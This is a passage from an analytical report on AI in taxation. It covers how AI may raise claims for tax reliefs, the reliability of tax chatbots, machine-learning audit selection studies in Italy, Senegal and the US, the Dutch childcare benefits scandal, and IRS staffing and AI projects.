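| Take-up (share of eligible people who claim) | 40% | 80% |
| Cost of the relief to the government | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| Total cost of making the claims | $800 million | $160 million |

With AI, twice as many people would claim, but together they would spend $640 million less on doing so. That is a clear gain, because the wasted effort benefited nobody. The extra $4 billion would go from the government to people who were always legally entitled to it but had been deterred by the complexity of the rules.

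The country may still be worse off, depending on how the government replaces the $4 billion and who the new claimants are. Benzarti's results suggest that the effort of claiming deters richer people more, so the new claimants of a relief for individuals could be richer than the old ones. Small firms, however, claimed corporate refunds least often.

A jump from 40 to 80 percent may be too much to expect. If AI raised take-up only by the 6.8 points that separated accountants from unlicensed preparers in Zwick's study, the relief would cost about $4.7 billion. But those were all paid preparers, and AI would also reach people who have no adviser.

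A government that expects the increase could halve the relief to $500 and keep the cost at $4 billion, although the original claimants would each lose $500. Mistaken claims are harder to plan for. If a million people who do not qualify also claim the $1,000, the government loses another $1 billion, and it may not find out who they are without an audit.

### Two rushes of claims

Twice in recent years, without any help from generative AI, heavily marketed advice has persuaded many businesses to claim a tax relief. In 2020 Congress created the Employee Retention Credit for employers that kept paying their staff during the pandemic. The credit was eventually worth up to $26,000 per worker, and employers could claim it years later by amending old payroll tax returns. Promoters offered to handle the claim in return for a share of the money.

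The IRS received so many claims that it stopped processing new ones in September 2023. In June 2024 it reported on a review of more than a million claims, worth about $86 billion. Between 10 and 20 percent showed clear signs of error, and another 60 to 70 percent carried what the IRS called an unacceptable level of risk. Only 10 to 20 percent looked low-risk. These are risk ratings, not audit results, so they do not measure how many claims were wrong. The IRS had also not yet paid the claims it reviewed, which were probably worse than the earlier ones.

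Better figures exist for Britain, which gives tax relief to companies that spend money on research and development. Its scheme for small firms also paid cash to loss-making companies. Specialist agents sold help with claims, often for a percentage of the relief. HMRC at first believed that error and fraud were low, but after it started checking claims at random, its estimate for 2020–21 rose nearly fivefold.

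| Year | Share of research relief lost to error and fraud | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21, first estimate | 3.6% | £336 million |
| 2020–21, after random checks | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million |

All of these are HMRC's estimates for large and small companies together. The accountants' institute ICAEW reported the first two, Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) the next two, and the consultancy ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* the last. For the small-firm scheme alone, the 2020–21 estimate rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). ICAEW also reported that about half of all claims broke the rules in some way.

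At its peak, the loss was almost twice the £0.7 billion that HMRC attributed to avoidance across the whole tax system in 2023–24, and it came from a relief that Parliament designed for companies to claim.

HMRC reduced the losses partly by making it harder to claim. Companies must now submit a form detailing their research, and some must tell HMRC in advance that they plan to claim. HMRC also doubled the number of staff who check these claims, and the government merged the small-firm scheme with the one for large companies. HMRC projects a rate of about 5.3 percent for the two following years, but its estimates can be very wrong without random checks, as its first estimate for 2020–21 was.

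In both countries, how advisers charged probably mattered as much as the price. The accountants in Zwick's study billed by the hour or by the form, so they gained little from finding a client another refund. An agent who takes a share of the refund has a reason to submit doubtful claims, but a company that charges a monthly fee for a chatbot does not. So AI could increase the number of honest claims without repeating either episode. But agents can use AI too, and a model that writes convincing accounts of research projects would weaken HMRC's new form as a check, since the form only helps if false claims are hard to describe.

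### Chatbots at tax time

CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* cites an Adobe poll in which 26 percent of Americans polled were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Shibu (2026), in *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*, describes the same 26 percent as workers who *plan* to use AI to help them file. Asking a chatbot what a form means would count as help, so the poll does not show that AI prepared a quarter of returns.

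CBS News also mentions a user of the social network X who said that the chatbot Grok had increased a tax refund by $1,400. The refund alone does not show whether the increase came from a tax relief the user had overlooked or from a mistake the IRS has yet to notice.

Shibu reports a study from Loyola University Chicago in which chatbots got a simple tax question wrong two thirds of the time. Tax professionals also complained that chatbots misread digits on documents. Farris (2026), in *AI is creating a new class of tax liability*, writes that accountants now have to correct clients' AI-generated errors before they lead to an audit. Accountants have an interest in saying so, and they mostly see the clients who had doubts or ran into trouble.

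These reports are much more negative than DAPLab's test, in which the best model got 64 percent of invented returns fully right. Real taxpayers may do worse because they may be using a weaker free model and may not know which facts matter. Even a 64 percent score would leave more than a third of returns with at least one mistake.

The main problem with the IRS's own collection chatbot is that it is unhelpful. It answers questions about unpaid balances and missing returns from a script, without generative AI. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, tested it in March 2025. In *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), TIGTA reported that 29 of 206 scripted conversations needed improvement, for instance because a link was broken. The chatbot also failed to recognize or adequately answer 44 of the 53 search terms inspectors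 entered. "Debit Card" only brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced computer code.

The inspectors did not test whether the chatbot's answers about tax law were correct. The IRS says it has since fixed the broken links and inadequate answers. In IRS surveys, 80 percent of taxpayers found the agency's chatbots unhelpful, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, as reported by MeriTalk. Taxpayers who get no useful answer from the official chatbot may well turn to a commercial one that always gives an answer.

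IRS staff also make mistakes. Inspectors asked tax questions at IRS walk-in centers during the 2025 filing season and did not get full assistance on 30 of their 91 visits, according to Bramwell (2026) in *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*. Greenback Tax Services' *IRS Walk-In Centers Gave Wrong Tax Answers in Nearly Half of Visits* counts 28 wrong answers on the other 61 visits. Greenback sells tax help, so it has a reason to stress the failures. Still, a chatbot that was wrong a third of the time might be an improvement for people whose only alternative is a walk-in center.

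Taxpayers are responsible for their returns, no matter who gives them bad advice. In the two rushes of claims, officials could look for the promoters behind large batches of similar claims. But there may be no promoter if thousands of people make the same mistake because they asked the same chatbot.

### Whether cheap compliance makes the law more complex

One worry is that AI will make complicated tax law tolerable and legislators will write more of it in response. Voters who never see the rules have little reason to complain about them. The Tax Foundation points out that taxpayers or their preparers already use software for 94 percent of individual returns, but growing complexity has canceled out the time saved. Brady counts 9,630 changes to the tax code since 2000, more than one a day, and says most of them added rules, thresholds or reporting requirements.

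The IRS's estimate of the time the brokers' form takes, for example, rose from 674 million hours in 2022 to nearly 2.2 billion after Congress extended the form to digital assets. Congress probably would not have required billions of forms if clerks had to type them. In this case, though, the extra complexity also helps the IRS check returns.

The longer record does not clearly support the worry. Brady lists the length of the instructions for the main individual tax return as 17 pages in 1965, 52 in 1985, 142 in 2005 and 262 in 2025. The instructions tripled in length between 1965 and 1985, before tax software was common, and less than doubled between 2005 and 2025. However, the number of pages added rose from 35 in the first period to 120 in the last.

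Congress also simplified tax law while software was cheap. In 2017 it raised the standard deduction, which made filing easier for about 30 million Americans. It made the increase permanent in 2025, in a law that also added deductions for tips, overtime pay and interest on car loans.

Low take-up gives legislators another reason to create tax reliefs, because it makes the reliefs cheaper. Legislators can announce a relief that would cost $10 billion if everyone eligible claimed it, and expect it to cost only $4 billion. If AI helped nearly everyone claim, the relief would cost close to the full amount, and legislators might create fewer of them. This would happen only if official forecasts accounted for the higher take-up.

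Tax authorities may add complexity as they try to control claims that are easy to produce. Confidence that electronic invoicing will simplify compliance has already fallen, from 59 percent of respondents in 2024 to 36 percent in 2026, in a Deloitte survey reported by Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters links the drop to the cost of electronic invoicing and the lack of a common standard. Even so, 85 percent of respondents expected AI compliance software to help.

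The evidence is stronger for the enforcement route to greater complexity than for the legislative one. No one has shown that legislators write more complicated reliefs because software has made filing easier, but HMRC did add requirements after problems with research claims grew. If AI can meet those requirements as easily as it fills in the claim, HMRC will have to ask for something harder to fake or check more claims itself.

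## How AI selects tax returns for audit

A tax authority can examine only a small share of returns. Italy audits about 2 percent of sole proprietors' returns, according to *Refining public policies with machine learning* by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues. If AI helps taxpayers produce more doubtful claims and the authority cannot hire enough people to check them, it has to choose its audits better. An audit selection model can help by scoring returns so that officials can decide which ones to examine. Premise 2 is that enforcement capacity does not grow as fast as tax planning gets cheaper. These models are a good place to start testing that premise, because researchers have measured how much they help.

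### From past audits to a ranked list

An authority typically builds and uses a model in five steps:

1. It collects returns it has already audited, along with the extra tax each audit found.
2. A program searches those returns for combinations of entries that went with extra tax, such as high costs and low sales in a particular trade.
3. The resulting model gives each new return a score, which is either a predicted chance that the return is wrong or a predicted amount of extra tax.
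4. The authority ranks the new returns by score.
5. An official looks at the returns near the top and decides which to audit and what to ask about.

The Italian researchers used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 1,000. Each tree sorts returns through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether turnover exceeds a certain amount. The model predicted evasion on individual returns poorly, explaining only 13 percent of the variation in what audits detected. But an authority that picks thousands of returns only needs those with high predictions to owe more, on average, than those with low predictions.

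### The chance of an error and the money at stake

The choice of score in step 3 can completely change who gets audited. Suppose an authority has time to audit two of these four invented taxpayers:

| Taxpayer | Chance of an error | Extra tax if there is one | Expected extra tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner claiming a credit for a child | 80% | $1,500 | $1,200 |
| Plumber | 60% | $4,000 | $2,400 |
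| Landlord | 40% | $9,000 | $3,600 |
| Investor in a chain of partnerships | 15% | $60,000 | $9,000 |

If the tax agency ranks returns by the chance of an error, it audits the cleaner and the plumber and can expect $3,600 in extra tax. If it ranks them by expected extra tax, it audits the investor and the landlord and can expect $12,600. However, nearly three quarters of audits like the investor's and the landlord's would find nothing, compared with 30 percent of audits like the cleaner's and the plumber's.

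In a simulation of IRS audit selection, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) found that models that predicted the amount owed brought in significantly more revenue than a model that predicted whether a return was wrong by more than $200.

Staff time can change the order again. If an official can check the cleaner's claim by mail in two hours but needs 60 hours for the partnerships, the cleaner's audit brings in $600 an hour and the investor's only $150. IRS officials give a similar reason for auditing many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers: these audits are narrow and quick. But *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners yields more than $12, against $5 for people with below-median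 incomes.

### Returns that nobody audited

Past audits are a biased sample because officials didn't choose them at random. For example, if inspectors in a country with 1,000 dentists audit a dentist only after a tip from a former employee, they might audit 20 and find that 16 owe more tax. A model trained on those audits will treat dentistry as a strong sign of evasion, even if only 50 of the 1,000 dentists cheat.

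The bias can also shield people from audits. If inspectors have never audited a vet, the model's score for vets depends entirely on audits of other trades. If that score is too low, inspectors will keep passing over vets and never discover the mistake. Economists call this the selective labels problem, because the authority learns the correct answer, or label, only for the returns it audits.

Audits selected for risk give a biased picture of taxpayers, and the standard remedy is to audit some at random. Dentists chosen at random, for example, resemble other dentists, so a high rate of problems among them would be a warning about the whole profession. The IRS runs random audits through its National Research Program and relies on the results for its long-standing scoring formula. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) trained its models on about 71,900 of these audits, covering 2010–14.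 To avoid bias, it kept 791,900 risk-selected audits from 2014 alone out of the training data.

In the simulation of IRS selection, though, models trained only on random audits raised between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less than models trained on both random and risk-selected audits, and their results varied more. Random audits also use up staff time on many people who owe nothing.

Pakistan assigned all its income tax audits at random in some years. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, trained models on those years and applied them to years when officials had targeted some or all of the audits. The real program lost about $1,700 per audit after costs, whereas the models' choices would have gained about $2,800. Picking taxpayers whom an audit would induce to pay more in later years was better than picking those from whom it would recover the most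 money immediately.

Selecting returns at random corrects the bias in who gets audited, but a model trained on the results can still learn only from what examiners find. The IRS estimates that examiners miss nearly half of the underreported tax, so the model will tend to score a return as compliant if it contains the kind of evasion they usually overlook.

### Replaying Italian audits

Italy's tax authority had no random audits for Battaglini and colleagues to use, so they used audits that were done late. Officials have five years to audit a return, and they audit some returns only in the fourth or fifth year. Officials could have chosen those returns earlier, so the late audits showed what they would have found by acting sooner.

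The researchers had data on 19 million sole proprietors' returns and about 258,000 audits. They trained the model on 80 percent of the audited taxpayers from 2007–09 and used the other 20 percent to replay the authority's decisions. In each local office, they removed the tenth of early audits with the lowest predictions and tried several replacements:

| What replaced the weakest 10% of audits | Evasion detected | Evasion recovered |
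|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| Average audits | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| The model's choices among returns audited later | +39% | +29% |
| The model's choices among all returns | +83% | +65% |

The third row is the main result. The tenth of audits that were replaced had produced only 3.1 percent of the detected evasion. Their replacements produced about 42 percent of the original total, roughly four times as much per audit as the average. The last row is speculative because it relies on the model's predictions for returns that nobody audited.

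Much of this gain did not require sophisticated AI. Linear regression, which long predates machine learning, raised detected evasion by 31 percent. A tax authority could therefore gain a lot by starting to rank its audits statistically, but would gain less by later switching to a better model.

The 39 percent increase in detected evasion was worth €175 million a year, but the 29 percent increase in recovered evasion only €28 million. About 7 percent of audited taxpayers appeal, and another 37 percent neither pay nor appeal in time. The €28 million is probably too low, because the researchers counted tax as recovered only from people who paid in full and on time. Still, people found to owe very large amounts often do not pay. The two increases also came from different rankings of returns, one for each goal. Ranking returns by predicted evasion raised recovered tax by only 10 percent.

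The exercise was a simulation, and officials may have audited some of the later returns because of information that had not existed earlier. Battaglini and colleagues checked for this and found that early and late audits with similar predictions detected similar amounts of evasion. A larger limitation for premise 2 is that they studied sole proprietors, who evade tax mainly because nobody else reports their income. The results are weak evidence about multinationals or wealthy investors.

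### Inspectors against a formula in Senegal

The Italian simulation assumed that officials would carry out whatever audits the model picked. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested an algorithm in Senegal's real audit program, in which inspectors had previously chosen every case. For full audits at a firm's premises, inspectors picked half the cases and the algorithm picked the other half. For desk audits, which one inspector carries out from the office, inspectors and the algorithm picked equal shares, and the rest were chosen by lottery.

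Senegal had too few digital records of past audits for the algorithm to learn from, so Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues wrote a formula simple enough for inspectors to follow, as they explain in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (2022). The formula gave a firm points when its declared sales were lower than customs records, government payments or its trading partners' reports implied. It also gave points, with less weight, for looking unusual compared with similar firms, for example by reporting a very low profit margin. The firms with the highest four-year totals in each tax office went on the audit list.

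Audits picked by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those picked by inspectors, detected 47 percent less evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption. Another version of the paper by Bachas and colleagues reports 89 percent less detected evasion, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but inspectors did better in both versions.

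Part of the explanation may be that inspectors knew which cases they hadn't chosen themselves and could leave them until last. The formula also treated low declared sales as a warning sign, so it selected smaller firms, where there was less money to find. In the 2019 program, the firms chosen by inspectors had declared sales 53 percent higher on average than those chosen by the formula.

The early results also point to a shortage of data. Only about 28 percent of taxpayers appeared in third-party records such as customs data. The algorithm's cases were more likely than the inspectors' to uncover evasion when such records existed, but less likely when they did not. A more sophisticated model would not have solved this problem. Bachas and colleagues estimate that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately, which they attribute to the inspectors' expertise.

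In a different experiment in Senegal, the algorithm did better than officials. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared the two in the country's first digital property tax census. The officials did worse apparently because they knew too little, not because they were colluding with owners. A World Bank blog post on the experiment reports that officials undervalued the wealth of the richest. The results of the two experiments probably differ largely because anyone can see a large house from the street, whereas an inspector may know from experience which shopkeepers hide their sales.

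### Audits that find nothing at the IRS

The IRS has far more data than Senegal's tax authority, but it does not know whether its newest models work better than the methods they replaced. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) reviewed models for individuals, medium-sized corporations and large partnerships. These models learn how entries usually relate to one another from current returns rather than past audits, and flag returns that do not fit the pattern. This avoids the bias in past audits and could reveal new kinds of noncompliance, but an unusual return may be correct. TIGTA recommended using the results of completed audits to improve the models.

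One model picks out the three issues on an individual return that most deserve an examiner's attention. Replacing a manual process with this model let the IRS move 14 employees to audit work. IRS managers estimate that these employees could assess an extra $26.1 million in tax a year, or nearly $1.9 million each. The clearest financial benefit in TIGTA's report therefore came from freeing people to do audits. The IRS had no comparable figure for how much the model improved the audits.

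The IRS also tested a model that selects individual returns. In the pilot, the audits it selected produced more assessed tax per hour of work, but a larger share of them ended with no change to the tax owed. The example of the cleaner and the investor shows how both can happen at once. By May 2025 the IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

The no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed, is a standard IRS measure of how well it selects returns. A high rate means examiners spend time on people who owe nothing more, and those people bear the stress and expense of an audit. But officials who try only to keep the rate low will choose returns with small, likely errors over those with large, uncertain ones.

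The rate can also look better than it should. GAO's *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024) found that when someone does not answer an IRS letter about a refund, the IRS withholds the disputed money and records the audit as a change. Between 2017 and 2022, 25 to 36 percent of the audits selected by its main system for these credits ended because the taxpayer did not respond. Some of those people were probably entitled to the money. When the IRS uses such results to plan future audits, it may select people who are unlikely to answer its letters.

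For businesses, the IRS had even less evidence. In March 2021, it began using its model for corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets, but four years later it had no specific data on what those audits found. By April 2024, the partnership model had led to 82 audits of 2021 returns, but none had finished. The IRS had tested some of its models before launching them, partly by checking them against old audits, but TIGTA found no adequate process for comparing the models with earlier methods once they were in use. The IRS agreed to monitor the models as far as its staffing allows.

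### Race and the choice of target

Even a model that works well can concentrate audits on particular groups. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from information such as names and addresses. They found that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most people of any race are never audited, so the gap is small in percentage points. It was 0.81 to 1.24 points in the 2023 version of the study, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*.

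GAO cites an estimate from the same research that differences in audit rates among people who claim the EITC account for 78 percent of the disparity. The gap is especially large for unmarried men with dependents. The IRS audits Black men in this group at about 14 times the overall rate, and other men in the group at six times the overall rate.

Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the racial disparity in audits of EITC claimants to the IRS's decision to prioritize overclaimed credits over other kinds of underpaid tax. If the IRS audited the same number of EITC claimants but chose them by total underreported tax, a smaller share of those audited would be Black. Examiners would spend more time on business income and less on whether a child qualifies. Each audit would cost more, but the IRS would detect more noncompliance.

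Differences in compliance may explain some of the remaining gap, since people who claim complicated credits have more opportunities to make mistakes. But the results suggest that the IRS need not accept racial disparity in order to audit efficiently. Selecting returns with a fairer target also uncovered more unpaid tax, although the IRS would have to pay for the longer audits.

Fairness reduced detection more in the Italian simulation. Under a strict rule that every replacement had to come from the same income group as the audit it replaced, the gain in detected evasion fell from 39 to 18 percent.

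### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The worst known harm from a tax authority's risk model happened in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority also pays benefits, and from 2013 it used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many had made only a minor mistake, such as leaving out a document, but had to pay back the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes. After a parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an unprecedented injustice, the government resigned in January 2021.

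The model was only one cause of the harm. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. The demands for full repayment came from a strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Under a milder rule, a parent with a high score might have faced only a review and a small bill. The harm a model can do therefore depends heavily on what officials do to the people it flags, and on whether those people can get mistakes corrected quickly.

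Under data protection law, an authority that uses personal data in a score has to show that it needs the data for that purpose. In December 2021, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million after finding that its use of nationality data, including in the risk model, was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the tax authority another €3.7 million in April 2022 for putting people on a blacklist of suspected fraudsters without a proper basis. But removing a sensitive field is not enough to prevent unequal treatment, since the American disparity arose even though the IRS did not use race.

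The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who may receive or keep essential benefits. High-risk systems are subject to requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping. A model like the Dutch one would probably fall into this class. The Act treats ordinary audit selection more leniently, because its preamble says that AI for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement. Data protection law still applies to audit selection.

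### Schemes in plain sight

Audit selection models are most useful when a taxpayer conceals something. They help less with the design-firm owner's return because she disclosed how she turned her bonus into a capital gain. The tax authority already knows about the money and has to persuade a court that it was really pay.

A model trained on past audits could learn to flag returns like hers, but only after officials had challenged similar schemes and recorded the extra tax. The audits of medium-sized corporations that the IRS closed in fiscal 2023 took more than a year on average, and a court case can add several more years. Advisers may have moved on to another scheme by then. A model that looks for unusual returns might catch a new scheme sooner, but the scheme will look less unusual as more people use it.

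The data can also be misleading when the law is uncertain. If the authority drops the owner's case because it has too few lawyers, the audit ends with no change. A model trained on that result would score similar returns lower, even if a court would have ruled against her.

Selection models could still flag more such returns for the authority's lawyers and, after the authority wins a test case, find the other taxpayers who used the same scheme. But the authority has to win that first case, and better ranking does not improve its odds. At a 60 percent chance of winning, the owner's $200,000 has an expected value of $120,000 to the authority, before litigation costs.

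## Staff, budgets and AI in tax authorities

A selection model ranks tax returns for audit, but officials still have to carry out the audits, answer the taxpayers' advisers and collect the money. An authority that improves its models while losing many of those officials may have less enforcement capacity than before. The IRS had more AI projects than ever in 2025, but between September 2024 and January 2026 it lost more than a third of its audit and collection staff.

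### What the IRS uses AI for

The IRS reported 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and had 126 by June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Part of the increase comes from better record-keeping, because the IRS had started 43 projects before August 2022 that it did not list until 2023 or later. Of the 126 projects, 84 began in the three years to June 2025, so the number of projects roughly tripled in that period.

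Of the IRS's 126 AI projects, 77 were still in development. Forty-three were for detecting fraud and checking compliance, and 18 of those were running. The largest group, 59 projects, was meant to make the agency's own work more efficient, for example by summarizing meetings, answering employees' questions about their benefits or rewriting 60-year-old code in a modern language. Some of these could help enforcement indirectly. One analyzes old cases from the appeals office to improve later audits and appeals. Models that select cases for audit do little to improve either.

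The number of projects is a poor measure of capacity. More than a quarter of the entries on the IRS's list did not explain how the project would benefit the agency, and the list left out several AI tools that help investigators build criminal cases. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that when TIGTA examined five AI projects in 2026, four had no documents showing how staff had tested the data. IRS managers told the inspectors that staff had done the checks but had not prioritized documenting them. The IRS agreed to fix this.

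The IRS has also spent little on AI. The two units that do most of its AI work put their AI costs at $58 million in fiscal 2024, less than half a percent of the agency's spending that year. That figure leaves out some staff and maintenance costs.

### A third fewer auditors and collectors

In 2022 Congress gave the IRS nearly $80 billion over ten years, in the Inflation Reduction Act, and more than half of it was for enforcement. The agency used the money to hire quickly in fiscal 2024, then shrank even faster in fiscal 2025:

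| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Revenue from audits | about $7 billion | $10 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Individual audits closed per full-time worker | 103 | 82 | 71 |
| New audits of high-income individuals | 4,326 | 4,052 | 3,692 |
| New audits of partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| New audits of large corporations | 1,400 | 1,263 | 1,483 |

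The staff numbers come from an August 2026 TIGTA report, summarized in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. Staff numbers had fallen further, to 17,517, by January 10, 2026. The revenue figures for 2024 and 2025 come from The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026), and the last four rows from the IRS's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*.

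Evidence that the IRS was finding more tax per hour of staff time would count against premise 2. The closest measure the IRS publishes is the number of audits closed per worker, which has fallen by a third since fiscal 2021, when it was 108. The target for fiscal 2026 is 95. AI probably did not cause the fall. In fiscal 2024 the IRS focused on richer taxpayers, whose audits take longer, and it was also training thousands of recruits. The measure also misses any increase in the tax found per audit. Still, there is no sign in these figures that AI has let examiners get through more work.

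The IRS started 30 percent fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than the year before, and 27 percent fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000. The IRS also paused new small-business audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year (Erb 2026, *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025*).

The IRS expects to start 2,264 audits of high-income individuals in fiscal 2026, 39 percent fewer than the 3,692 it started in fiscal 2025. Slowey (2026), in *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts*, compares the 2026 figure with 6,786, which would be a fall of two thirds, but 6,786 was the target for fiscal 2025.

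The staff cuts cannot explain all the changes in the table. Most of the fall in new partnership audits came in fiscal 2024, while the IRS was still hiring, and new audits of large corporations rose by 17 percent in fiscal 2025 despite the cuts.

### Why the staff left

AI did not replace the employees who left the IRS. In 2025 the Trump administration set out to shrink the federal government and offered employees pay until the end of the fiscal year if they resigned. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, oversaw the cuts at the IRS, according to *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2026), a Reuters report. In *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, Holtzblatt (2026) told a House subcommittee that Congress had taken back 92 percent of the enforcement money it granted in 2022.

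The IRS had also been losing capacity long before that. Between 2010 and 2021, Congress cut the agency's enforcement funding by 26 percent after inflation. The share of individual returns that the IRS audited fell from 1 percent for 2010 to 0.3 percent for 2020. The extra tax that auditors said people owed fell from $63 billion in 2010 to $32 billion in 2018, in 2023 prices, according to Congressional Budget Office figures cited by the Peter G. Peterson Foundation (2026). Two of the AI projects on the IRS's list date from 2008, so the agency was using some AI throughout this decline.

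The cuts' share of the 35 percent fall in audit revenue in fiscal 2025 is harder to determine. Audits often take years, so most of the money collected in 2025 must have come from audits that began before the cuts. The cuts could still have caused the fall if departing staff left those audits unfinished. One in four revenue agents, who handle the more complicated audits, left between January and May 2025. But a few large settlements can also change the total a lot from one year to the next. TIGTA more cautiously describes audit revenue as rising and falling at the same time as staffing (Bramwell 2026, *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*). It expects the effects of the cuts to become clearer over time.

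Meanwhile, the IRS has more to check. The 2025 tax law created a deduction for overtime pay but did not require employers to report the overtime separately for the first year, so workers had to calculate the deduction themselves. By April 14, 2026, 25 million people had claimed it, equal to about 15 percent of the number of individual returns filed in 2025. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, had estimated that 9 percent of households and other tax units would benefit. Holtzblatt, who works at the center, doubts that differences in definition explain the gap and worries about mistaken claims. The IRS will probably have no reliable data on compliance before the deduction expires at the end of 2028.

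### How fewer audits could weaken the models

IRS officials told GAO that the cuts could eventually damage the selection models too. Most of these models are trained on the results of finished audits, and with fewer examiners the IRS finishes fewer audits. With less data to train on, the models select returns less well, so the remaining audits find less tax and more of them end with no change to the return.

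Suppose the IRS audits 1,000 partnerships a year and 50 of those audits uncover a certain scheme. A model trained to detect that scheme then gets 50 new examples a year. If audits fall by three quarters, as new partnership audits did between fiscal 2023 and 2025, it gets only about 12. That may be too few for the model to tell the scheme from ordinary business, especially if advisers keep changing the details.

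The damage would be slow at first, because old audits remain useful as long as the law and taxpayers' behavior stay the same. Officials were most concerned about new tax laws, which can make old audit results a poor guide. A model trained on returns filed before 2025 has no examples of mistaken overtime claims. If AI also speeds up the invention of new schemes, training data will go out of date sooner, and the IRS will need more audits to update it.

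Models that look for unusual returns are less exposed, since they learn from current returns instead of past audits. But the IRS still needs audits to find out whether the flagged returns are wrong.

An official in the IRS's research unit told GAO that the agency might never use one model for ranking returns because, after the staff cuts, the program it was built for may no longer have anyone to carry out the audits.

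People who build the models left as well. The research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, about a tenth of its staff. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three quarters of its people. Another team, under the chief technology officer, lost half its staff, and the officer paused or suspended support for 10 of the 11 projects it had been supporting. About 80 percent of the IRS's AI projects depend at least partly on contractors, and the office that handles contracts lost over 40 percent of its staff in two months.

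GAO's findings use data from the first half of 2025, and the IRS may have recovered some of the lost skills since then. It rehired some of the AI specialists it had dismissed, though others had found jobs elsewhere. But when GAO published its report in March 2026, the IRS had still not worked out which AI skills it was short of. It agreed to do so.

### The case for an AI-first IRS

IRS leaders argue that the agency can do more with fewer people. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks investing in AI is more cost-effective than hiring agents, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What Are The Trump Administration’s Intentions For The IRS’s Modernization?* Frank Bisignano, who became the agency's first chief executive in October 2025, has promoted what Heckman (2026) calls an "AI-first IRS" in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*.

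Bisignano told Congress in March 2026 that he had never found a document showing why the larger workforce under President Biden was the right size. Government Executive (2026) reported that there is no such analysis for the current workforce of around 75,000 either. That number is not unusually low, since the IRS had 73,000 employees in 2017, at the bottom of its previous decline. TIGTA calls the headcount consistent with past staffing but warns that the cuts came fast and drove out many experienced employees (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*). The IRS needs those employees to train models and judge their output, which is why Holtzblatt argues that machine learning can supplement staff but not replace them.

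Three sets of revenue figures seem to support Bisignano, some more strongly than others. The first is the record $5.3 trillion that the IRS collected in fiscal 2025. This total is almost no evidence of how well enforcement worked, because enforcement brought in only $93.8 billion, less than 2 percent of it. Most of the rest is tax that employers withhold or that people pay without enforcement action. Revenue from individual income tax grew by 8.6 percent that year, while revenue from business income taxes fell by about 14 percent. None of the totals are adjusted for inflation.

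Total enforcement revenue fell less than audit revenue in fiscal 2025, dropping 5 percent from a record $98.7 billion, because the IRS collected more unpaid tax. TIGTA attributes most of that increase to automated letters, which the IRS had paused at times during the pandemic. In fiscal 2025, the IRS sent about 3.2 million of these letters to people who had not filed returns, after sending none in fiscal 2023. So automation helped the IRS collect more unpaid tax with fewer staff, but it was an old kind of automation, and part of the gain came from resuming the paused letters.

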